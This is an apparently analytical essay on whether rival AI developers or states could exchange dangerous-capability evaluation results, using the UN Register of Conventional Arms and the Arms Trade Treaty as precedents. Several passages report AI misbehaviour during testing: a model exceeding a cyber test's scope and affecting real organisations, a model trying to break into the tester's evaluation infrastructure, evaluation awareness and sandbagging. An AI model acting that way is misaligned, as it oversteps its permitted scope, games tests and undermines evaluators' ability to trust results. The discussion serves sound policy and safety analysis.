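# Sharing frontier AI evaluation results between rivals: lessons from conventional-arms transparency

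## What an evaluation result says and what it gives away

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test these models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, runs these evaluations. Its first two years of research covered more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic publishes long reports on tests of its own models, and METR, an independent evaluator, examines some models before release.

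The public often sees only a summary of evaluation results. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report gave aggregated results to illustrate broad trends, as the trade body techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregation combines details into totals, averages or broad classes so that readers cannot see individual items.

Two rival companies or states could each be safer if they knew some of the other's evaluation results. But a result can reveal how strong a model is, and a full report can show how to get the same ability out of another model. States have long faced a similar problem with tanks, aircraft and artillery. In response they built transparency regimes, standing arrangements under which they report agreed facts to one another or to the public. These regimes differ in how much detail a state reports and in whether anyone can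 check it.

### From hazard to decision

An evaluation begins with a hazard, meaning a particular harm and the kind of person who might cause it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separates two chemical and biological hazards. In the first, a person with a basic technical background makes a known weapon with the model's help. In the second, someone develops a novel weapon because the model can replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic regards as the limiting factor.

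Nobody can test the harm itself, so testers write tasks that stand in for it. In cyber security, a common task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Testers then use prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. AISI explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it used to give its agents internet access in cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI put the model Mythos 5 through one such challenge, the model also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic places on its general-release models.

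The tasks yield a score, the tester compares it with a threshold, and a decision follows. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the new model had reached the lower chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. It then kept the biological safeguards it had already put on an earlier model, Fable 5. Thresholds like these are described in words, so someone must judge whether a score meets them. The decision can also involve more than whether to release a model. Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5.1 with tighter safeguards for general use and Mythos 5.1 with looser ones for vetted users.

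In a hypothetical case, a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out a serious intrusion for someone without expert skills. Its testers write 200 tasks, 50 each on finding flaws in source code, turning a flaw into a working attack, moving from machine to machine inside a network, and escaping detection. They set the threshold at 100 solved tasks. If the model passes it, the company will offer the unrestricted version only to vetted users.

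With a plain prompt and one attempt per task, the model solves 70 tasks. The testers then add hacking tools, improve the prompt and allow ten attempts, and the same model solves 130: 48 on finding flaws, 41 on building attacks, 29 on movement and 12 on escaping detection. The higher figure is the relevant measure of the hazard, since an attacker can also get tools and try ten times.

### What a rival learns from each part

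The company could report its result at five levels of detail. The least detailed, a threshold report, gives only a yes or no on whether the result is above the agreed level. The most detailed would include transcripts, the complete records of what the model wrote and did.

| Part of the report | The danger | The model's strength | How to reproduce the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: yes or no | Whether a model of this class has passed the agreed level | Only that it solves more than 100 of the 200 tasks | Nothing, beyond the fact that someone has done it |
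| Score: 130 of 200 | How far past the level it is, and how fast the gap grows from one model to the next | A figure to set beside the rival's own | Little, though it gives the rival a mark to aim at |
| Results by task | Which defences need work first | A profile of strong and weak points | Which skills are within reach, and so where effort would pay |
| Elicitation method | How much effort an attacker would need | How much of the score came from the testers' work | Much of the recipe, which the rival can try on its own model |
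| Transcripts | The exact attacks | How the model plans, recovers and fails | Working attack steps, and text on which to train another model |

A reader can interpret a yes or no only if they know the tasks and the threshold. A rival that has never seen the 200 tasks will be alarmed by the answer "above" but learn almost nothing from it. Rivals therefore need some agreement about the test before they can usefully share even the most minimal report.

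A recent disclosure came close to this bare form. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named a set of newer standards that the findings do not affect. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they will not publish their methods. A rival laboratory learns from this that such a search can succeed, which is useful, but it still has to do the search itself. Saying so little also did harm, because people who know that a danger exists but not how large it is will guess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

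Scores and task results leave readers less to guess about a model. In the invented case, a score of 12 out of 50 on escaping detection helps defenders, because it suggests that good monitoring would still catch the model. The rival also learns from it where the company's model is weak. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out a subtler risk, that someone trying to build a dangerous ability can use a quantitative test to measure progress towards it. This concern applies most when the rival has the tasks as well as the score.

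The elicitation method is more sensitive than any of these because it can work on other models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which markedly improved language models' performance on many tasks and was valuable to evaluators. Developers later built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Developers can thus use a technique meant for measuring a model's upper limit to raise its everyday performance. In the 200-task case, the rise from 70 to 130 came from the method alone, so a rival that copied the method might get a similar jump from a model it already has.

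Some reports describe a result in words and omit most of the numbers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" in AI research and development. METR had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final text. Readers learn the direction and rough size of the change without learning how to reproduce it, but they have to trust METR's judgement and, to a degree, Anthropic's information.

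### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model that solves a task fairly has the ability the task demands, but a failure may be the testers' fault. Had the company stopped after its first pass, it would have truthfully reported 70 solved tasks and a model below the threshold. A rival that receives the answer "below" therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried, which is the information the company has most reason to withhold. A company or state that wants a low result can also easily mislead others by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities and then reporting the result honestly.

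Models may also recognise that they are being tested, an ability that cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) calls evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model believes a test is real work. However, the figure does not prove that Mythos 5.2 held anything back on cyber tasks, because it concerns alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations examine what it can do.

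A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on that knowledge, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often it acts. cheema explains that an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of which way the awareness pushed the behaviour, or how far. Without that estimate, readers know that the result may be off but cannot correct it.

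It is less clear whether models would deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence of their attempting it spontaneously. That summary dates from January 2026, several model generations ago. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as limitations of its analysis that models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more prevalent, than the company believes.

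High scores also need careful interpretation, because models sometimes cheat. AISI described a cyber test that had no solution because its staff had accidentally misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. To tell whether a model solved a task or cheated, someone has to check the transcripts, which a rival is least likely to receive.

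### Why rivals might share, and what they risk

Rivals still have reasons to share results. Some harm crosses borders regardless of who builds the model, and it can start during testing. When AISI, a British institute, ran a cyber test on an American company's model, Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI counted this as one of several such incidents across the sector. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls, and described the changes publicly, hoping to help others who do similar work. Misuse also crosses borders. Bucknall and colleagues cite agreements between the United States and China to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency as a recent case of rivals cooperating against criminals neither can stop alone.

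A government that knows nothing about a rival's models has to guess how capable they are. Cautious planners guess high, which can push them to hurry their own programmes and cut back on testing. A believable report that a model lies below an agreed level could ease that pressure, while a report that it lies far above could add to it, particularly if the government receiving the report had guessed low. If a regime expects states to report only reassuring results, other states will soon learn to treat silence as a sign of a worrying one.

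Warning time is a more dependable benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Likewise, if one side learns from a rival's results that models can now find a certain kind of flaw, it can start repairs before criminals on its own territory have such a model.

In the early 1960s the United States set a precedent for a leader sharing safety knowledge with its adversary. It gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to a clear common interest in preventing accidental escalation, and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. Evaluation results fit this precedent only when a tester can describe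 the danger without describing the method.

Against the benefits the same authors set four risks of cooperation on AI safety research:

- Joint work may advance dangerous abilities in general, since some safety techniques also make models more capable.
- It may help the rival in particular, through the findings or through the knowledge and resources that come with the project.
- It may expose sensitive information outside AI. A study of what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
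- It may give a hostile partner openings for harm, such as a chance to plant a back door in shared software.

The 200-task evaluation could run into all of these problems. If the company hands over the tasks, developers may train models to do them and so spread the ability. Sharing its elicitation method would help the rival get better performance from its own models. Tasks that imitate the control systems of a real power grid would reveal what the testers know about national weak points. And if the two sides ran the test together, each would need access to machines that the other could tamper with.

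Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation and judged research on verification mechanisms and on protocols to be less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are technical means of confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. They mostly test statements that all parties already know, so using them need not reveal much new information. Still, an inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware, and a rival could hide a weakness in the verification tool and later feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a bug. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, record what the parties already understand, although states may bend the drafting to their own advantage. Evaluations rank as more challenging largely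 because of elicitation techniques, sensitive subject matter and the privileged access that joint testing can require.

The paper reaches this ranking by reasoning about each area in turn, and it does not set out to weigh the benefits. It does not advise rivals to avoid evaluations, and it finds less danger in joint work on a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, or on making tests more reliable. It also concerns joint research on methods. A company that reports only a score, or whether a model crossed a threshold, does not reveal its elicitation method or give anyone access to its machines, so exchanging only results should avoid much of the risk that the paper attributes to evaluations.

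### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats call steps of this kind confidence-building measures. States use them to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding, usually by sharing information, without limiting their forces. They became popular during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) gives as examples nuclear-crisis hotlines between governments, reports on weapon transfers, invitations to observe military exercises, and exchanges of data on troop movements. The measures are often voluntary. States unwilling to stake their credibility on a treaty may accept them, and can change or abandon them with little trouble.

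The 2023 paper records a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants proposed "dataset and evaluation sharing" as one confidence-building measure for AI, alongside hotlines, incident sharing and collaborative red teaming, in which several parties probe a model together for dangerous behaviour. Companies would pool test material on refusals, the cases in which a model declines a harmful request, which is narrower than exchanging evaluation results. They could then measure their models against common benchmarks, and small companies that cannot hire many outside experts would benefit from the work of those that can. On chemical, biological and nuclear subjects, the material would be public information that is sometimes hard to find.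 The participants acknowledged that American export rules restrict what companies may share with foreigners about certain weapons-related technologies, and that refusals guard only against known dangers.

The proposal dates from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. Shoker and colleagues treated safety research and performance research as separate, and thought that companies could therefore share evaluations while holding back what makes models stronger. Two years later, Bucknall and colleagues identified an overlap, since an elicitation technique serves both. The workshop also set cyber risks aside as a topic that deserved its own forum. AISI's 2026 testing accident involved cyber security, as do many of the evaluations in Anthropic's system card.

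An exchange of results has more in common with another measure on the workshop's list, the system card, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the findings of red teaming. Outsiders can learn about a model's abilities from a card without getting access to the model or to the research details they would need to copy it. But they have trouble confirming what the card says. In 2023 the cards often described a base model, before safety training, while the public could use only the later version. Shoker and colleagues added that adversaries may have several reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their base models can do. They recommended backing the cards with collaborative red teaming. This suits partners better than rivals, because visiting testers may need the kind of access to models and test systems that a hostile state could abuse.

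## The UN Register of Conventional Arms: voluntary reporting

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a public record of the international trade in heavy weapons. Governments submit the data voluntarily each year. The UN General Assembly set it up in December 1991, the year after Iraq invaded Kuwait, to prevent an "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms". *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) describes the premise that openness about arms deals builds confidence between states and gives some warning of a dangerous build-up. Holtom has been a consultant to four of the expert groups that review the Register, so the paper is an insider's account, though a critical one.

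### What governments report

By 31 May each year, governments report the heavy weapons they exported and imported in the previous calendar year. The register covers seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Armed drones now fall under aircraft or helicopters. At a minimum, governments give the number of items in each category that they sent to or received from each country. They can add the type of weapon in a "Remarks" column. A government with no trade to declare can file a nil return saying so.

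Governments may add background information on the weapons their forces already hold or have bought from domestic factories. Small arms, such as rifles and light mortars, have a status between this optional information and the seven main categories. The General Assembly encourages states "in a position to do so" to report transfers of small arms as well, a formula diplomats call "seven plus one".

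The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) runs the Register and publishes the reports. In *Submission of national reports to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2025), UNODA told governments that their data would appear in both an annual report by the secretary-general and an online database. UNODA (2026) later promised only the database, citing a UN-wide review of how the organisation carries out its mandates.

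About every three years the secretary-general appoints a group of government experts to review the register's rules. The 2016 group had members from 15 states, including China, Russia and the United States (United Nations, 2016). Much of the experts' work is updating definitions as weapons change. The 2003 group lowered the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres and added shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The 2006 group lowered the minimum size for warships from 750 to 500 tonnes. The 2016 group recommended naming armed drones in the title of the combat aircraft category.

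The experts have moved more slowly on what the Register should cover. They have discussed small arms since 2000 without making them a full eighth category, and according to Holtom and colleagues every group has also debated whether to treat home production like imports. The General Assembly went a little further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted the resolution "Transparency in armaments". In the 2022 version, it had invited states to supply data on home production and holdings as background information, "pending further development of the Register". It now "calls upon" states in a position to do so to provide the data alongside their imports and exports, though still voluntarily. It also decided to adapt the Register's scope in line with the secretary-general's recommendations that year.

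### Comparing two reports of one transfer

The Register has no inspectors. Its main built-in check is that both the exporter and the importer report a deal, so anyone can compare their one-line entries. In its report for 2017, for example, Poland listed 23 items in the tank category sent to Czechia and three sent to Germany. If the two recipients also reported, their entries for imports from Poland should show the same numbers.

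In *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, Wezeman (2019) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared exporters' reports with importers' reports for that year. He found 306 lines in the exporters' reports, but half could not be compared because they concerned countries that had not reported at all. Of the 81 lines that should have had a counterpart, only 20 matched. On the importers' side, 20 of 53 comparable lines matched. He counted numbers as a match even if they differed by up to 25 per cent.

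Most of these disagreements can arise without anyone lying. One government may count a vehicle as an armoured combat vehicle while the other leaves it out. The exporter and importer may record a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January in different years. The United States does not report weapons that it leases or lends, because it still owns them, but the countries that receive them often do. Wezeman also found that about a quarter of all lines described things outside the Register's scope, such as the museum pieces that make up most of Britain's export reports.

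A mismatch therefore shows that something needs explaining, but rarely shows the cause. Exporters named as recipients 15 countries that had reported nil imports for 2017. Some may have received an old tank for a museum, and others may have left out a real delivery, but a reader can't tell which from the two reports alone.

The check fails when both sides leave a transfer out. Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus in 2017, and neither country reported them, although the delivery was announced at the time. The check also fails when the exporter omits a delivery and the importer files nothing. The United States reported sending South Korea the first 18 of 36 Apache attack helicopters in 2016 but did not report the other 18 the next year, and South Korea submitted no report for 2017. Researchers noticed both gaps only because officials and the press had talked about the deliveries.

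Still, when both the exporter and the importer report a transfer, it is harder for either to keep a detail secret. Australia reported importing American missiles or launchers in 2017 but entered the number as "Not declared", while the American report listed four. China also wrote "Not declared" for missiles sent to Pakistan, and Sweden wrote "Classified". Wezeman thinks missiles are a special case because they are ammunition, and stocks of ammunition often reveal more about a state's ability to fight than its number of tanks or aircraft does. Even Britain and Japan, which he ranks among the most open countries, did not disclose the size of their missile stocks.

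### How many governments report

Participation peaked in 2001, when 124 governments reported. It stayed above 100 until 2006 and then fell. Wezeman found reports from only about a quarter of the UN's 193 members on transfers in 2016 (45 reports) and 2017 (48). By the end of August 2022, only 40 governments had reported on 2021. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) that this would be the lowest level in the Register's history if the number did not change.

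The number changed, because governments file late. At the 2026 conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, a binding agreement with its own reports, Nijs gave the Register's totals as of 23 August that year (*Status of Reporting*, 2026). He listed the reports in the database and a smaller number on UNODA's website. The last column below adds the two. The earlier counts come from Holtom and colleagues, UNIDIR and UNODA.

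| Year of filing | Year of the transfers | Earlier counts | Count on 23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 37 in the summer, 40 by the end of August, 41 by the end of September | 65 |
| 2023 | 2022 | 74 | 79 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 65, later 71 | 72 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 75 | 76 |
| 2026 | 2025 | | 72 |

The supposed record low for 2021 had thus grown by more than half. UNODA also appears to have slightly overstated the more recent decline in the Disarmament Yearbook, which reported a fall from 74 filings in 2023 to 65 in 2024. The later totals are 79 and 72. Comparing the latest year with older ones tends to show a decline because states have had longer to file for the older years. The figure of 72 for the 2026 cycle, taken less than three months after the deadline, will probably rise too.

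Counts of reports differ for reasons besides lateness. When the UN published its annual report on 2017, it had 36 submissions. Four more governments had filed theirs in an old database that the UN had stopped using, and the compilers probably overlooked them. Eight others, including China, France and India, reported after the cut-off. Counts can also differ because a "2024 figure" may mean reports filed in 2024 or reports on transfers made in 2024.

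Even with these corrections, the decline since 2001 is large. About 70 to 80 governments now report, compared with more than 120 at the peak. Yet the volume of major arms transfers in 2021–25 was the highest for any five-year period since the end of the cold war, according to SIPRI (2026).

### Why the nil returns stopped

Most of the decline in reporting came from governments with nothing to declare. Their nil returns made up 59 per cent of submissions on average in 2000–2003 and 10 per cent for 2020. According to the 2016 expert group's figures, the UN received 113 reports in 2007, of which 53 per cent (about 60) were nil returns, and 54 reports in 2015, of which 26 per cent (about 14) were nil. Nil returns therefore account for about 46 of the 59 fewer reports. The number of governments reporting exports barely changed, at about 31 a year, while the average number reporting imports fell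 from 42 in 2008–2011 to 27 in 2012–2015.

The loss of nil returns matters because a government that files one tells its neighbours that it bought no tanks or combat aircraft. If it files nothing, they cannot tell whether it bought nothing or bought weapons in secret. The 2016 experts considered nil returns as important for building trust as reports with entries in them.

The 2022 experts, whose findings Holtom and colleagues summarise, gave several reasons why governments do not report. Many have no staff assigned to collect the data, and some have to report on the same trade to several bodies. UNODA has limited capacity to follow up with them. Other governments see little link between the Register and the dangers they face, such as terrorism and organised crime. In much of Africa and Latin America, the pressing problem is illicit small arms, which the Register's seven categories leave out.

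Lack of staff cannot be the whole explanation. For 2017, 18 UN members sent nothing to the Register even though they had already done the work of reporting almost the same minimum data on major arms under the Arms Trade Treaty. Most absentees were not opposed to the idea either. No state has ever voted against a transparency resolution, and of the 163 that voted for one in 2011 or 2013, 69 did not report at all in the years 2011–2015. When the Assembly asked members whether the low status of small arms was discouraging governments from reporting, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied over the next two years. SIPRI (2024) described the reasons for low participation as "not well understood", which seems fair. Low perceived relevance fits this pattern better than lack of capacity does, but nobody appears to have tested the two explanations against each other.

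Participation has partly recovered since the low years, and two changes have made reporting easier. The first is the rolling nil return, which the 2016 experts recommended. A government that does not plan to import or export any major arms can file one nil return valid for up to three years. This saves small states work, but it makes the return partly a statement of intent, whereas an ordinary nil return describes a year that has ended. Luxembourg, for example, filed a rolling return in 2017 that covered 2016 and, in advance, 2017.

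The second change lets parties to the Arms Trade Treaty tick a box on their treaty report so that UNODA can also use it for the Register. In the first year, 18 governments with public treaty reports ticked it, though 11 of them seemed to have reported to the Register anyway. By August 2026, 41 of the 70 governments that had filed treaty reports for 2025 had agreed to pass them on. It is not certain that either change caused the recovery. UNODA has also translated its reporting website into all the official UN languages, published a guide and held yearly training sessions.

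### What the reports made visible

Most of the largest exporters kept reporting, and most of the Register's value comes from their reports. Nine of the ten largest exporters in 2013–17 reported for 2017, compared with three of the ten largest importers. For 2018, SIPRI counted eight of the top ten exporters and again three of the top ten importers. Because a few countries sell most of the world's heavy weapons, the Register captures around 90 per cent of the trade by volume, according to UNODA's estimate, even though most governments file nothing.

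Exporters' reports also cover transfers that importers leave out. Half of the exporters' entries for 2017 were for transfers to countries that did not report, and some gave the first public information on the deal. France reported sending more than 600 armoured vehicles to nine countries, in numbers that nobody had disclosed before. China and Russia, which are generally secretive about their arms sales, have supplied much new information this way. UNIDIR notes that all of the 20 largest exporters of 2012–2021 had reported publicly, to the Register or under the Arms Trade Treaty, whereas only a handful did so 30 years earlier.

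The best-known practical use of the data came in 2008. Ukraine had just reported delivering tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in 2007. Soon afterwards, pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons to Kenya. Journalists, and arms specialists working with the UN, investigated the trade and found that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan, then part of Sudan. Holtom and colleagues say that governments used Ukraine's report in confidential talks, and that its publication also allowed public debate about Kenya's role.

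The Register did not uncover the diversion by itself. An entry showing tanks going from Ukraine to Kenya looks like an ordinary sale, and without the hijacking it might have raised no questions. But once people had a reason to ask, they had an official Ukrainian statement that earlier shipments existed and that Kenya was the declared buyer. Wezeman similarly argues that most of the Register's data are available elsewhere and are valuable largely because a government has officially acknowledged them.

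### What the reports leave out

Governments can report every year and still disclose very little. Russia declared that it had delivered 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 but did not name the type. Belarus identified the four aircraft it reported sending to Serbia that year as MiG-29s. Russia's report met the minimum standard, and a neighbour could tell from it that Vietnam's air force had grown. To judge the threat, the neighbour would still want to know whether the aircraft were armed light trainers or modern fighters. China and Russia have reported bare numbers for 30 years, and Holtom and colleagues think this limits how much confidence the reports can build.

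Some deliveries never appear in the Register. Russian media, the manufacturer and the president's office all reported that Russia delivered up to 15 MiG-29M aircraft and up to 15 Ka-52 helicopters to Egypt in 2017. Russia left them out of its report, and Egypt did not file one. Wezeman could not establish why such omissions happen. He suggests mistakes in compiling the data, or an agreement between the two governments not to report the deliveries.

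The Register has a larger gap because it is designed to record transfers between countries. A state that builds 100 tanks for its own army need not report them, though it should report 100 tanks bought abroad. Only four governments supplied data on home production in the 2022 cycle, down from an average of 21 a year in 2008–2011 and 10 in 2012–2015. Licensed production widens the gap. When a country assembles foreign-designed weapons from kits, no complete weapon crosses a border, and governments generally do not report the deal as a transfer. UNIDIR warns that more states are turning to such arrangements.

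The Register does not treat home production like imports, and the 2016 experts considered whether this made it "inherently discriminatory". Countries without an arms industry have to reveal most of what they acquire, while the main producers can leave much of theirs undisclosed. This difference also works against the Register's purpose, because an army equipped from domestic factories can be just as destabilising as one equipped from abroad. Holtom and colleagues favour treating home production like imports, although they doubt that this alone would persuade many more governments to take part.

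An exchange of AI evaluation results would have the same gap if developers had to report only when they released or sold a model. A developer can train a powerful model, test it and use it internally without offering it to others. Like the home-built tank, that model would go unreported. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so a rule tied to release or sale would have missed them. To cover such cases, the duty to report would have to begin when a developer trains or tests a model.

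### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the UN Register and 30 others in the UN system. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review by the secretary of state that Trump had commissioned a year earlier. Trump gave no reason specific to the UN Register, only that remaining in or supporting the listed bodies was "contrary to the interests of the United States".

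Others offered explanations for the US withdrawal from the Register. The National Association for Gun Rights, an American lobby group, welcomed it in *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* as a blow to "global gun control schemes". The group said participating countries must submit detailed reports, but reporting is voluntary, and small arms are only an addition to the Register's seven main categories. The Independent attributed the decision to Trump's long-standing distrust of multilateral institutions. That explanation better fits the breadth of the withdrawal list, which also includes bodies concerned with cotton, timber and climate change.

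The Register has no membership to resign from, so under the order, withdrawal from a UN body means that American agencies stop taking part in it or funding it, as far as the law permits. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026) expressed regret at the decision and said that all UN bodies would carry on with their mandates. UNODA sent its usual request for reports in February.

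The order has had no visible effect on the number of reports. Governments had filed 72 by late August 2026, close to the 75 that UNODA had counted for the previous cycle by February, even though the earlier cycle's count allowed much more time for reports to arrive. Other governments therefore do not seem to have followed the United States in leaving. However, Nijs's totals do not identify the countries, so they do not show whether the United States itself filed.

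The United States accounted for 42 per cent of world arms exports in 2021–25, according to SIPRI figures relayed in Yenişafak's *Global arms transfers surge 9.2% as Europe triples imports, SIPRI reports* (2026). If it stops reporting, the number of reports falls by only one, but the remaining exporters' reports can cover at most 58 per cent of the trade. Importers' reports could fill in some of the rest. European governments are the most likely to provide them, since 36 of 47 reported for 2017, and Europe has more than tripled its arms imports. In the Middle East, only one of 15 governments reported for that year, so American deliveries there would largely drop out of the Register.

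## The Arms Trade Treaty: binding reports with details withheld

The Arms Trade Treaty made reporting on the arms trade a legal duty for the states that join it. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, it entered into force in December 2014, and it now has 118 parties. It mainly regulates exports; for example, a government must refuse a sale if it knows the weapons will be used to commit genocide. The treaty also aims to build confidence among its parties through transparency, and it relies on yearly reports to do so.

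### What Article 13(3) requires

Article 13(3) of the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) requires each party to report by 31 May on its arms exports and imports in the previous calendar year. The reports must cover the Register's seven categories of heavy weapons, as well as small arms and light weapons, which governments report to the Register voluntarily. The requirement excludes weapons that a state builds for its own forces, as do the Register's main categories.

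Governments still have a good deal of discretion over what they report. They may report either the transfers they authorised or those that took place, and they may "exclude commercially sensitive or national security information". The article defines neither term and assigns nobody to review what a government leaves out. It also sets no penalty for filing late or not at all.

A government can also keep its whole report from the public. Under the article, reports "shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties". This leaves unclear whether anyone else may read them, and in practice the reporting government decides. Each part of the ATT Secretariat's *Arms Trade Treaty Reporting Template*, the form that most parties use, has a box where the government marks whether that part may be public. If it ticks "no", only the secretariat and the other parties can see that part. Reports withheld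 in this way are called restricted or private. In its report for 2023, Finland published its exports but restricted its imports.

The form also offers a milder way to protect a secret, by letting a government report the financial value of a transfer instead of the number of weapons. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, explains that the form's designers added this option because the duty to report was binding and they wanted governments to have an alternative to leaving the entry blank. Reporting only one of the two figures also hides the price per weapon, which a competitor could otherwise calculate.

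### Whether the duty produced more reports

Nijs presented the secretariat's figures on 27 August 2026. For each year, the table compares the share of due reports received by that date with the share received when the secretariat first presented that year's results, usually in the August after the deadline.

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Filed by August 2026 | Share filed by August 2026 | Share filed when first presented | Restricted, as a share of reports filed |
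|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 72% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 63% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 54% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 60% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | not given | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 54% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 57% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 58% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 57% | 30% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 64% | 31% |
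| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The fifth column, which is the fairer comparison, shows a sharp fall in the first three years and a partial recovery since. The fourth column appears to show a steady decline, but governments have had longer to file for the older years, as with the Register.

Much of the fall came from new members. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a reporting rate of 68 per cent for 2024, as of 19 March 2026. The rate was 83 per cent among the 61 states that already had to report for 2015, which implies that only about half of the newer members had filed. Many of them lack an established system for controlling arms exports, so they have no ready records to report from.

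Lack of capacity explains some of the missing reports. By 5 October 2025, 23 parties had never filed a yearly report, and 17 of them were least developed countries or small island states. However, such countries also filed nine of the 50 reports for 2024 that arrived on time. France, a major exporter, had not filed four months after the deadline, although the secretariat lists it among seven "regional champions" that help other governments report.

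Comparing the treaty with the voluntary Register is one way to see what the legal duty adds. Stohl and Bramlett counted 72 treaty reports and 68 Register reports on 2024 transfers, both as of 5 October 2025. The reporting rate was higher under the treaty, at 64 per cent of the states due to report, compared with about 35 per cent of UN members for the Register. But states that join a treaty on arms transparency are probably more willing than others to report, even without a legal duty.

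Fifty-seven governments reported under both the treaty and the Register, and 15 parties reported only under the treaty. One of the 15, Palestine, cannot report to the Register because it is not a full UN member. So the treaty's reporting duty may have produced reports from up to 14 governments that could have reported to the Register but did not. But Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname sent a voluntary report to the Register and had not sent the compulsory treaty report. Lebanon and San Marino had never sent a treaty report.

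The treaty seems to have helped the Register mainly by giving governments a finished report that they could use twice. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025), María Jimena Schiaffino, then chair of the UN's review of the Register, said that treaty reports made up more than half of the Register's submissions in 2024. Some of the governments that sent them would have reported to the Register anyway. Even so, the Stimson Center's *ATT Annual Reports in Review* (2018) now looks too harsh in concluding that the treaty had given no impetus to greater reporting, on the grounds that governments that ignored the Register also ignored the treaty.

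### Whether the reports became more detailed

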